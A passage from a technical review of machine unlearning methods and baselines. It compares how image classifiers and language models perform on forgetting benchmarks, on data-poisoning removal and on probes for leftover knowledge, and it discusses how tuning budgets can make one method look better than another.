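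Gradient ascent uses only the forget set. Random relabelling draws new labels for the forget set on each pass. Lanyon and colleagues tested it under the name Random Labels.

The last two baselines, EU-k and CF-k, come from *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022). Both freeze the early layers and train only the last $k$ layers on the retain set. EU-k (exact unlearning) first resets those $k$ layers to untrained weights, while CF-k (catastrophic forgetting) starts from their current weights and so needs fewer passes. Goel and colleagues reasoned that late layers hold most of the dataset-specific information and that early layers take the most computation to train. If $k$ equals the number of layers, EU-k becomes retraining and CF-k becomes continued training.

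Goel and colleagues compared EU-k and CF-k with four older methods at forgetting one class from a five-class subset of CIFAR-10. Retraining took 12.3 seconds, and the retrained model classified none of the deleted images under their old label. EU-k with ten layers took 10.8 seconds and classified 2.0% of them under their old label, with almost the same overall test error as retraining (32.6% against 32.5%). CF-k with ten layers took only 5.2 seconds, but the figure for deleted images was 15.6%.

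The older methods did much worse. Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights, took 142 seconds, and the model still gave 94.6% of the deleted images their old label. Amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the training updates that involved the deleted data, took 1.7 seconds, but its test error was 74.3%, close to the 80% expected from guessing among five classes. It is meant for cases where the deleted data affected only a few updates, and here the data had affected all of them. The claims made for the older methods fail in this setting, and retraining would have been better and faster than Fisher forgetting.

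Goel and colleagues also showed that forgetting a class is an easy test. In their interclass confusion test, they swapped the labels on some cat and dog images, trained a model on the data, and then applied each method to forget the mislabelled images. A model retrained without those images doesn't have this source of confusion. Resetting and retraining only the last layer passed the class-removal test, but it left much of the confusion between cats and dogs, even on unseen images.

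The same test shows a limit of methods that only erase. If half the cats and dogs have the wrong label, the original model can do little better than guess between the two on new images. The retrained reference does much better because the remaining labels are correct. To match it, an unlearning method has to learn from the retain set, which gradient ascent does not use.

### The 2023 competition

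A competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, produced many new alternatives to these baselines. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) is the organisers' report. The 1,121 teams that entered received a model that estimates people's ages from photographs and had to remove the influence of some of the people in its training data. Their methods could take at most about a fifth of the time needed for retraining.

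The organisers scored forgetting by trying to tell unlearned models from retrained ones. For each deleted image, they recorded how confident many models of both kinds were in the correct answer, then looked for the cut-off, or pair of cut-offs, that best separated the two groups. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that this attack mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. With a small constant $\delta$, the estimated difference is

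$$\hat{\varepsilon}=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\;\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

If the attack does no better than chance, both error rates are 0.5 and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is about zero. If both are 0.1, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is about $\log 9$, or 2.2. The organisers combined the values for all the deleted images into a forgetting score $\mathcal{F}$, where higher is better. They then multiplied $\mathcal{F}$ by two ratios of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained reference's, one on the retain set and one on the test set.

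Triantafillou and colleagues concluded that the top entries did better than existing algorithms under this scoring, and that the ranking of the leading methods stayed stable when the scoring procedure changed. This is evidence of progress, but mostly under one way of measuring it. Researchers still had to test whether the leading entries worked on other data and networks, and how they compared with baselines given the same tuning budget.

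### Eighteen methods under one budget

Cadet and colleagues ran such a comparison with 18 methods: continued training, gradient ascent, random relabelling, the seven top-placed competition entries and eight methods from the literature, including EU-k, CF-k and gradient difference. They tested nine combinations of five image datasets and two architectures, ResNet-18 and TinyViT. For each method and combination, they tried 300 hyperparameter settings, then applied the best one to ten original models trained from different seeds. Using ten models avoids the worst of the seed problem that Lanyon and colleagues described.

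They ranked the methods in two main ways. Retention deviation adds up how far the unlearned model's accuracy is from the reference's on the retain, forget and test sets:

$$\text{RetDev}=\sum_{S}\left|\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on }S}{\text{accuracy of the retrained model on }S}-1\right|$$

The ideal value of this measure is zero. Unlike the competition's accuracy ratios, it also penalises a model for being more accurate than the reference. Indiscernibility is $1-|2m-1|$, where $m$ is the accuracy of a simple membership inference attack on deleted and unseen images. It equals 1 when the attack is only as accurate as a coin toss.

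Cadet and colleagues then sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups for each combination. They also counted how often each method was on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beat it on both measures. Selected counts, out of nine, are below.

| Method | Best group, retention deviation | Best group, indiscernibility | On the Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued training | 8 | 6 | 3 |
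| Masked Small Gradients (2nd in the competition) | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Convolution Transpose (5th) | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Confuse-Finetune-Weaken (3rd) | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Forget-Contrast-Strengthen (1st) | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Random relabelling | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Gradient difference | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| CF-k | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| EU-k | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Continued training tied for first place on retention deviation, ahead of every published method from outside the competition. A simple baseline usually matches those methods. Gradient ascent, a common comparison in new papers, never reached the best group on either measure, so beating it proves little. Cadet and colleagues recommend gradient difference instead. EU-k failed to produce ten usable models in four of the nine combinations, and CF-k failed in two. Goel and colleagues had found both methods strong, but at forgetting a class rather than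 random images, so their good results hold in a narrower setting. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, CF-k still recognised 83% of the deleted images, when the target was 55%. The early layers, which CF-k leaves frozen, may have kept part of what the model had memorised.

The competition's winner, Forget-Contrast-Strengthen, fell to the middle of the ranking. Cadet and colleagues point out that the organisers had tuned methods on one dataset, with three values for each hyperparameter, and had tested only ResNet-18 on two datasets. The method's first place was also a result from a narrower setting.

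Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose performed better. Masked Small Gradients computes how each weight would change under gradient difference, resets the weights with the smallest changes, and trains on the retain set while limiting changes to the other weights. Convolution Transpose flips the rows and columns of the network's convolutional filters and then trains on the retain set. It is hardly more complicated than continued training, and it ran on average 10.6 times faster than retraining, compared with 5.7 times for continued training and 5.3 times for Masked Small Gradients.

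Both methods were in the best group for indiscernibility all nine times, but the margins were small. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, continued training scored 1.00 and each of them scored 0.99. U-LiRA, a stronger attack, provides better evidence. For each image, it compares the outputs of models that unlearned the image with those of models that never saw it. Cadet and colleagues used 640 unlearned models for each method they attacked and concluded that Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose resist the attack, but they did not conclude this about continued training. On this measure, newer methods beat the baseline, at least for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

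Group counts can hide large differences. Masked Small Gradients has the best pair of group counts, but with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 its test accuracy was 38%, compared with 54% for continued training. The group counts include this only as one "average" result. The Pareto count can exaggerate small differences, because 0.01 can decide which methods are on the frontier. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even the original model had a retention deviation of 0.01 and an indiscernibility of 0.98 before any unlearning. Its accuracy on training and unseen digits was already almost the same, so any method had little to remove.

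Cadet and colleagues also chose each method's settings by comparing its accuracy with that of the retrained model, which a real developer wouldn't have, since unlearning is supposed to make retraining unnecessary. This is fair to all 18 methods, but it probably makes them all look better than they would in use. If each trial takes a fifth of the compute of retraining, 300 trials take as much as retraining 60 times, so tuning saves compute only if the same settings work for many later requests.

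### Removing poisoned data

Developers might also use unlearning to repair a model after discovering that someone tampered with its training data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods on this task in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They altered a small share of the training images, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, and gave each method the full list of altered images to forget. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute, a limit inspired by the NeurIPS competition.

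One type of poison lowers the model's accuracy on everything. Test accuracy was measured after ten passes of unlearning. SCRUB, a newer method, trains the model to match the original model's outputs on the retain set and to diverge from them on the forget set.

| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, no unlearning | 81.7 | 77.2 | 69.6 |
| Continued training | 87.7 | 87.6 | 86.7 |
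| SCRUB | 85.5 | 85.5 | 84.2 |
| CF-k | 71.2 | 72.7 | 63.8 |
| EU-k | 49.9 | 50.7 | 43.3 |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Continued training did best. With 1,250 poisoned images, it closed 87% of the gap to the retrained model's accuracy of 89.2%. SCRUB did not do well enough to justify its added complexity, and EU-k and CF-k left the model less accurate than it was before unlearning. Gradient difference, the baseline that Cadet and colleagues recommend, did no better than guessing. This shows that testing against one baseline is not enough. Gradient difference may still be a good baseline in other settings, since the two studies used different tasks and tuning.

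Pawelczyk and colleagues also list retraining's accuracy beside each number of passes, from 87.0% at two to 89.2% at ten. Taken at face value, these figures mean that retraining for the same number of passes beat every unlearning method. They conclude that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining.

Continued training worked much less well against other types of poison. In a targeted attack, the altered images make the model misclassify a few chosen pictures while its general accuracy stays normal. Continued training kept the accuracy high but typically left the misclassification in place. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of targeted poisons on ResNet-18, but not on GPT-2, a small language model that Pawelczyk and colleagues also tested. No method removed every type of poison, so the broad claim that unlearning can undo the effects of bad data does not hold. This result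 does not refute a method proposed only for privacy requests, but it does limit where the method works.

They also designed a poison that makes leftover influence easy to measure. It adds random noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $\epsilon$, to some training images. After unlearning, the tester computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the clean version of each image, and then

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{\epsilon\,\|g\|}$$

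If the model never trained on that noise, $g$ and $\xi$ are independent and $I$ averages zero. A positive average means the model still carries traces of the noise. Most of the eight methods looked successful under an ordinary membership inference attack, but this test detected traces of the poison after every one of them.

One proposed explanation is that poisoned images move the weights in directions that clean images hardly affect, so further training on clean data can't move them back. In a linear regression experiment, the shift needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the updates from clean data. But linear regression is much simpler than a ResNet, and the explanation doesn't fit the first type of poison, against which continued training worked well.

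### What remains inside the network

All the accuracy scores so far come from the classifier's final answers. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, examined the features that the network passes to its last layer. They removed whole classes with several methods, then trained a linear probe (a new last layer on top of the frozen features) to test whether it could still recognise the deleted classes.

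Judged by final answers, the newer methods clearly beat continued training, but plain random relabelling, another simple baseline, matches SalUn. SalUn is random relabelling restricted to the weights that matter most for the forget set. After removal of one CIFAR-10 class, continued training still recognised 47.7% of that class's test images, while SCRUB, SalUn and plain random relabelling recognised none. Plain random relabelling's accuracy on the other classes was within half a point of SalUn's. Continued training did well for Cadet and colleagues because the deleted images there only had to become as hard to classify as unseen ones. It has no way to reduce accuracy on a whole class to zero.

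The linear probe recovered much of the lost accuracy. The percentages below are its accuracy on the deleted classes. Tiny-ImageNet is a larger dataset with 200 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained reference | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Gradient difference | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |
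| Random relabelling | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |

A high probe score is evidence of leftover knowledge only to the extent that it exceeds the retrained reference's score. The reference never saw the deleted CIFAR-10 class, yet a probe on its features recognises 77.4% of that class, because features learned from nine kinds of object also help to distinguish a tenth. This complicates Gao and colleagues' interpretation of the high scores, which is that the methods mostly disconnect the last layer from features that still encode the deleted class. On CIFAR-10, SalUn and random relabelling scored about 15 points above the reference, while SCRUB and gradient difference showed no excess that the probe could detect. With one CIFAR-100 class deleted, every method scored below the reference. The evidence of leftover knowledge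 is strongest on Tiny-ImageNet with 20 classes deleted, where all the methods in the table scored at least 24 points above the reference.

Gao and colleagues argue that a developer can bring a class's accuracy close to zero by changing only the last layer, with little effect on the other classes. This is because, in a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around their own average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards the same average. When they restricted existing methods to the last layer, the final-answer scores were comparable to those of the full methods. Editing one layer is therefore a simple baseline that matches the newer methods on these scores. This also explains why Goel and colleagues found class-removal tests so easy to pass. Tests that fine-tune the unlearned model can expose the same weakness.

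As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose a classifier whose last-layer weights for each class equal the average of that class's features. An unlearning method then has to change the features themselves, because it can no longer succeed by turning the weights away from them. They report that adding this classifier to existing methods greatly lowers the probe's accuracy on deleted classes while keeping accuracy high on the rest. Editing the last layer alone could not lower the probe's accuracy. But the reference itself scores well above zero, so the lowest probe accuracy is not necessarily the best match to retraining.

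### Similar images left in the training data

Even the retrained reference may not give the person who asked for deletion what they wanted if altered copies of the deleted image stay in the training data. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested relabelling and retraining from scratch on image models, using datasets they built with several such copies of each image to be deleted. They ran an attack that reconstructs training images from a model, and measured how closely the best reconstruction resembled the deleted image before and after unlearning. They report that the deleted image's influence could persist through its copies after either method.

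Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining falls short of the original definition of unlearning, which requires removing all of a sample's influence. But retraining matches the retrained reference by definition, so their result challenges the choice of forget set, as in the earlier example of the virology papers. A claim to have matched the retrained reference still holds, but a claim to have made the picture unrecoverable holds only where no close copies remain. Xu and colleagues report better results after adding robustness training to the unlearning methods. A developer could also search the training data for near-copies before unlearning and add them to the forget set.

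## Simple baselines for unlearning in language models

Language models follow instructions, so the easiest way to suppress some knowledge is to tell the model not to use it. The next easiest is to check each question or answer and block those on the forbidden subject. Neither method changes the model's weights. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) compared these measures, which they call guardrails, with fine-tuning methods on three benchmarks. They assumed a user who can only send questions and read answers, and who does not try to trick the model.

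### Prompts and filters

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich built the first of these benchmarks in 2023 to test their own method for making Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. It has 300 questions, and GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. Thaker and colleagues put a short instruction before every question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the series. This halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. With the same instruction, Llama-2-13B scored lower than the 7B model fine-tuned for 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored lower than every Llama-2 model. These comparisons suggest that larger models follow the instruction better, but they don't show that prompting beats fine-tuning on the same model.

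The instruction also lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.7% to 18.9%, while the fine-tuned model scored 55.7%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the sensible ending of a passage from four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Prompting barely lowered accuracy on two other general tests.

On TOFU, a one-line instruction did not change the answers. Thaker and colleagues therefore tried filters that check each answer before the user sees it. One filter uses a second model to check whether the answer contains information about any of the forgotten authors. Another adds a small trained classifier to Llama-2-7B, and the simplest searches for the authors' names. The table shows the percentage of forget-set questions each filter blocked and the percentage of retain-set questions that still got the right answer.

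| Filter | 1% of authors: blocked | 1%: still right | 10% of authors: blocked | 10%: still right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95 | 99.8 | 92 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 83 | 75 | 93 | 21 |
| Llama-2-7B with trained classifier | 97 | 99 | 97 | 93 |
| Name search | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 |

Name search works so well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. It would do badly on knowledge that isn't tied to a specific name. These scores are also not the ones TOFU defines, and Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a filter would fail the forget quality test. The filters succeeded at blocking answers, a narrower task than matching the retrained reference.

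WMDP needed a different design because its answers are single letters, which a filter cannot classify as dangerous or safe. Llama-2-7B first classified each question by whether it concerned biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question concerned either subject but would not suit such an exam, the main model was instructed to give a random incorrect answer. A simpler version put one instruction before every question, telling the model to answer incorrectly if the query could help to make a weapon. The table shows accuracy in percent.

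| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU | MMLU virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
| Instruction only | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 48.2 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 25.9 |

RMU lowered biology and cybersecurity scores much more than either guardrail did. The filter beat RMU on chemistry, but any reduction would have done so, because RMU left the chemistry score unchanged. The filter's main advantage was precision, since it preserved most of the model's performance on ordinary virology, which RMU reduced to chance. A paper that claims to remove dangerous knowledge without harming neighbouring subjects should therefore include a filter as a baseline.

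### Suppression without removal

Many researchers, including Maini and colleagues, object that guardrails are not unlearning, because the knowledge stays in the weights. The WMDP instruction shows this, because a model can avoid the right letter every time only if it knows which letter is right.

Thaker and colleagues accept that guardrails don't meet formal definitions of unlearning, but they point out that most benchmarks for language models test only outputs. If a prompt can match a fine-tuning method's score on such a benchmark, the score doesn't show that fine-tuning removed the data. They ask for tests that examine the weights directly. They also argue that nobody can withdraw data from weights that are already public, so unlearning for privacy matters only for models that users reach through a company's servers, where a guardrail could protect the data as well as fine-tuning does.

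The first point is sound and applies to any paper whose only evidence is a change in outputs. The second does not cover a developer who unlearns hazardous knowledge before releasing the weights for the first time, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the prompt and the filter. Thaker and colleagues also did not test hostile prompts, and expect guardrails to become slower and less accurate as the list of forbidden topics grows. A guardrail is therefore a fair baseline for claims about what ordinary users see, but not for claims about what the weights contain.

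### Knowledge editing

Researchers developed knowledge editing to correct individual facts in a model, such as the name of a president, usually with much less computation than fine-tuning. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned it into an unlearning baseline by replacing the fact with a refusal, so that the model answers that it doesn't know.

Five editing methods were tested. ROME treats part of a layer as a memory that maps a key (the subject of a fact) to a value (what the model recalls about it), and adjusts the weights so that the key retrieves a new value. MEMIT does this for many facts at once. AlphaEdit restricts the adjustment to directions that leave the layer's output for other stored facts unchanged. GRACE and WISE put edits in a separate memory, so the old knowledge can remain in the original weights, as it can with guardrails.

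The comparison covered two kinds of knowledge. Li and colleagues tried to make the models forget 40 of the real-world facts in TOFU, which the models had learned in pretraining. They also fine-tuned the models on PISTOL, a set of 400 questions about invented contracts, and then tried to make them forget 20 of those. Their summary score is one minus the word overlap with the right answers on the forget set, plus the same overlap on the retain set. The ideal score is two, and a model that forgets nothing or everything scores about one. The scores below are calculated from the overlaps they published. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer.

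| Method | Pretrained facts, Llama-2-7B | Pretrained facts, Mistral-7B | Fine-tuned facts, Llama-2-7B | Fine-tuned facts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| ROME | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| DPO | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |

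Li and colleagues conclude that WISE and AlphaEdit are strong baselines, especially for pretrained knowledge, where they outperform every unlearning method. This is true for Llama-2-7B, but on Mistral-7B gradient difference beats both. Gradient difference also does better on the fine-tuned facts with both models. It has an advantage, though, because it trains on the retain set and the editing methods don't. The study didn't compare the editing methods with NPO or RMU, so its results don't show whether they match stronger unlearning methods.

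ROME and MEMIT severely damaged the model when they made many edits in a row. Li and colleagues' simple remedy was to join several questions into one edit. This works for unlearning, where every question can have the same refusal as its answer, but not for ordinary editing. With 80 facts to forget on Llama-2-7B, joining them in groups of five raised ROME's score to 1.62 and MEMIT's to 1.63, compared with 1.60 for gradient difference.

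Rephrasing the questions recovered some of the forgotten answers. For Llama-2-7B, overlap with the right answer rose from 0.08 to 0.14 with AlphaEdit, from 0.28 to 0.46 with WISE, and from 0.30 to 0.42 with gradient difference. AlphaEdit resisted rephrasing better than gradient difference, but the edited model could produce odd text. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, it replied "204 years ago." Having the model write a suitable refusal for each question before the edit made the answers more relevant. In a study with 20 people, WISE with these refusals scored 2.9 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 2.6 for DPO and 1.6 for gradient difference.

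### A smaller forget set

Developers can also use the usual unlearning methods on less data. In 2025, Soumyadeep Pal and colleagues reported that, on the WMDP and MUSE benchmarks, unlearning on a small random part of the forget set, as little as 5%, worked about as well as unlearning on the whole set. They call this the coreset effect and found it with both NPO and RMU.

A random twentieth of the documents is a simple baseline for any paper that proposes a way to choose or weight the forget data. If it scores the same as the full set, a selection method has little left to improve. Removing the influence of every document should require information about every document, whereas suppressing a topic may require only enough text to identify it, so the coreset effect fits better with suppression. We can infer little from the effect about privacy requests, which aim to remove one person's records,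 because other documents cannot substitute for those records.

### Restraining gradient ascent

Plain gradient ascent fails because it goes on pushing after the model has forgotten. The gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$, so a tiny probability does not make the push fade away. In 2025, Wang and colleagues proposed weighted gradient ascent (WGA) to correct this one token at a time. As Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, write it, the forget loss is

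$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WGA}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\Big[\sum_i p_i^{\alpha}\,\log p_i\Big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th token of the answer. The factor $p_i^\alpha$ serves as a weight. With $\alpha=1$, a token whose probability has fallen to 0.01 gets a hundredth of the push that gradient ascent would give it. NPO also weakens its push over time, but it uses one weight for the whole answer. WGA can stop pushing on a token the model has forgotten and continue with the others, and it needs no frozen copy of the original model.

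Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose another repair, smoothed gradient ascent, in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*. It pairs each forget example with $K-1$ harmless examples. On TOFU these are the most similar questions in the retain set or, if none is similar enough, a safe reply such as "I don't know." A smoothing rate $r$ gives the forget example a weight of $-(1-\tfrac{K-1}{K}r)$ and each harmless example a weight of $-\tfrac{r}{K}$. The model learns examples with positive weights and forgets those with negative weights. With $K=4$ and $r=-2$, the forget example has a weight of $-2.5$ and each harmless one $+0.5$. A negative rate therefore amounts to gradient difference with carefully chosen retain examples.

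Pang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms gradient ascent, but the improvement varies by model. When forgetting 1% of TOFU's authors, the best rate raised forget quality from 0.054 to 0.405 on OPT-2.7B, but only to 0.097 from the same baseline on Phi-1.5B. On Llama-2-7B, no rate improved on gradient ascent's 0.0068. On MUSE's news articles, the score for retained knowledge rose from 0 to 1.95, while the retrained reference scored 55.0. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because their criterion requires only a score above zero, but a model that has lost over 96% of what it should have kept is not usable.

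Their TOFU results are better evidence for simple methods. Plain gradient ascent had higher forget quality than NPO with retain-set training on all three models, with nearly equal utility. With only two authors to forget, gradient ascent may not have run long enough to collapse the model. The results therefore support gradient ascent only for small deletions, and forget quality is noisy at the 1% level.

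### SimNPO: dropping the reference model

NPO compares the model's current probability for an answer with the original model's. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that this comparison misdirects the training, and they propose SimNPO, which drops the original model and uses the answer's own probability, adjusted for its length. With an optional margin term set to zero, the loss is

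$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y|x)\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Differentiating gives gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2s}{1+s},\qquad s = p_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}$$

Fan and colleagues identify two problems with NPO, both visible in the multipliers. NPO takes the same first step as gradient ascent, so nothing limits its updates at the start. That step also gives equal weight to an answer the model has memorised and one it has barely learned, though the second needs much less forgetting.

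SimNPO distinguishes between them immediately. Suppose $\beta = 2.5$ and two answers have equal length, but the typical token probability is 0.9 in one and 0.3 in the other. The values of $2s/(1+s)$ are then 0.87 and 0.09, so the memorised answer gets more than nine times the weight.

NPO also treats answers of different lengths unevenly. In the earlier example, where every token of a 33-token answer becomes half as likely, NPO's multiplier falls to 0.18. The same change per token in a five-token answer lowers it only to 0.83, so NPO keeps training strongly against the short answer even though both are equally forgotten token by token. In SimNPO, the corresponding factor, $2s/(1+s)$, depends on the typical probability per token and falls by the same amount for both answers.

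### How the trained baselines compare

*UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran these methods under one protocol, with seven tuning runs per method on TOFU. The TOFU columns below are for forgetting 10% of the authors with Llama-3.1-8B. The statistical score is out of 10 and combines forgetting with retention. For the judge's score, a language model rates the answers to forget-set questions for fluency, relevance, hallucination and correctness. BS-T, a newer method from Li and colleagues (2025), suppresses the original answer and the words the model would be most likely to use in its place.

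| Method | GPU-hours, seven runs | TOFU, statistical score | TOFU, judge's score | MUSE books, memorization (lower is better) | MUSE books, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 5.3 | 6.1 | 81.6 | 67.0 |
| Gradient difference | 4.8 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| WGA | 5.1 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 |
| SimNPO | 6.6 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 15.6 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 8.4 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 37.4 |
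| BS-T | 5.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 46.5 |

The original model has forgotten nothing, yet it gets 5.3 on the statistical score because the score's averaging method rewards full retention. The score's useful range is therefore narrower than its full range.

SimNPO beat NPO on the statistical score by 0.2 to 1.2 points for all six models that Yang and colleagues tried, and it took less computing time. On MUSE, it preserved more utility than NPO on both the books and the news articles, but left slightly more memorization on both. Dropping the reference model is still a good simplification, since it makes the method faster and improves most of the scores.

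On the statistical score, WGA closes 37% of the gap between gradient difference and BS-T on the smallest Llama model and 94% on the 3B one. On MUSE's books, it removed all the measured memorization and kept more utility than NPO. But the judge gave its TOFU answers less than 1 out of 10 on all three Llama models. WGA suppresses the answers about as well as newer methods do, but it doesn't leave readable text in their place. Whether it matches them therefore depends on whether the paper claims only forgetting or also sensible behaviour afterwards. *UnlearningSoup* has five authors, two of whom helped to develop BS-T, so this comparison is not fully independent.

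### How tuning budgets create winners

Seven runs each is an equal budget, but an unequal budget can by itself create a lead as large as the improvements that papers report. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 across reasonable settings. A researcher tries one setting of the old method and 40 of the new one, then reports the best score for each.

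If the scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the expected lead of the best of $n$ tries over a single try is

$$0.02\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of a standard normal variable. For $n=40$ the integral is about 2.16, so the new method appears to lead by 0.043 with no real advantage. Seven tries would give an expected lead of 0.027, so most of the benefit comes early. Even a researcher who gives the old method seven tries and the new one 40 should expect a spurious lead of about 0.016.

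Each of the 41 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new method, with 40 of them, beats the baseline with probability $40/41$, or about 98%. Pang and colleagues list nine smoothing rates on TOFU and one row for each baseline. Under the same assumptions, the best of the nine would beat any given baseline 90% of the time even if smoothing did nothing.

Real scores do not meet these assumptions exactly. Neighbouring settings tend to give similar results, so 40 tries count for fewer than 40 independent ones. Some settings are also truly better than others, and a gain from finding one survives a rerun. The paper should still credit that gain to the search, since the old method might have improved just as much with 40 tries of its own. If the spread comes from random seeds, the gain disappears on a rerun of the winning setting. A careful comparison gives both methods the same number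 of tries, then tests the chosen settings with new seeds and, if possible, on questions that played no part in the choice. The same applies to hyperparameter sweeps for tamper-resistance defences.

### Tuning the baselines properly

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) show in *Learning What to Forget* how much difference tuning can make. They propose ATWU, which learns a weight for each token in the forget text so that it penalises names and dates but not ordinary grammar. Before comparing it with older methods, they tuned each one with Bayesian optimization, an automated search that uses earlier results to choose the next setting to try. The main search had 50 trials per method on TOFU and 20 on RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures whom the model learned about in pretraining. On TOFU, each search began with the settings that the method's original paper recommended.

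The main score starts with the percentage reduction in what a judge model can still recognise in the forget-set answers, taking the worst case over several paraphrases. It then subtracts the percentage loss on the retain set, with a minimum of zero.

| Method | TOFU, 10% of authors (Llama-3.1-8B) | RWKU, ten people (Phi-3-Mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 8.5 |
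| SimNPO | 62.8 | 22.1 |
| WGA | 62.1 | 51.9 |
| RMU | 85.9 | – |
| ATWU | 91.7 | 58.7 |

After tuning, RMU beat several newer methods on TOFU, which Yüce and colleagues say contradicts earlier papers. They conclude that limited tuning budgets often hide strong baselines. Gradient difference beat NPO and SimNPO by a wide margin on RWKU but lost 37% of the retain-set score. On TOFU, it came last in the table. As with image classifiers, the ranking of the simple methods depends heavily on the test, so comparing against only one baseline is not enough.

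ATWU still came first on both benchmarks, leading RMU by 5.8 points on TOFU and WGA by 6.8 points on RWKU. Each method had only one final run, so it is not yet known how much of these leads would remain with new seeds.

One reason for the single runs is money. A final evaluation pass cost about \$180 in fees for the judge model, and at that price 50 passes would cost \$9,000. Yüce and colleagues therefore chose settings by a cheaper measure. On TOFU this was extraction strength, defined as

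$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $k$ is the smallest number of opening tokens that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. They looked for settings with high extraction strength on the retain set and low extraction strength on the forget set.

A measure that takes little compute can lead a search to choose poor settings. In their tests on a 1B Llama model, FUNDIAL nearly equalled ATWU on the difference in extraction strength (0.712 against 0.717), but scored 35.4 under the judge, against 78.1 for ATWU. After unlearning, a model can stop reproducing the exact wording of an answer and still give its content in other words. If the search favours such settings more for one method than for another, the comparison may be unfair even when both methods get the same number of trials.

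Yang and colleagues examined how much work it takes to find good settings. One training run on Llama-3.2-1B took about 10 minutes for gradient difference and 20 for NPO, while measuring only extraction strength took three seconds. Training loss cannot guide the search, because it keeps moving in the intended direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improves and then gets worse. The best settings often did not carry over to another model or dataset, so researchers had to tune again.

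Their alternative to repeated training is to average weights. EfficientSoup, one of their two procedures, trains two unlearned models that differ only in the random seed. It then mixes the better one with the original model,

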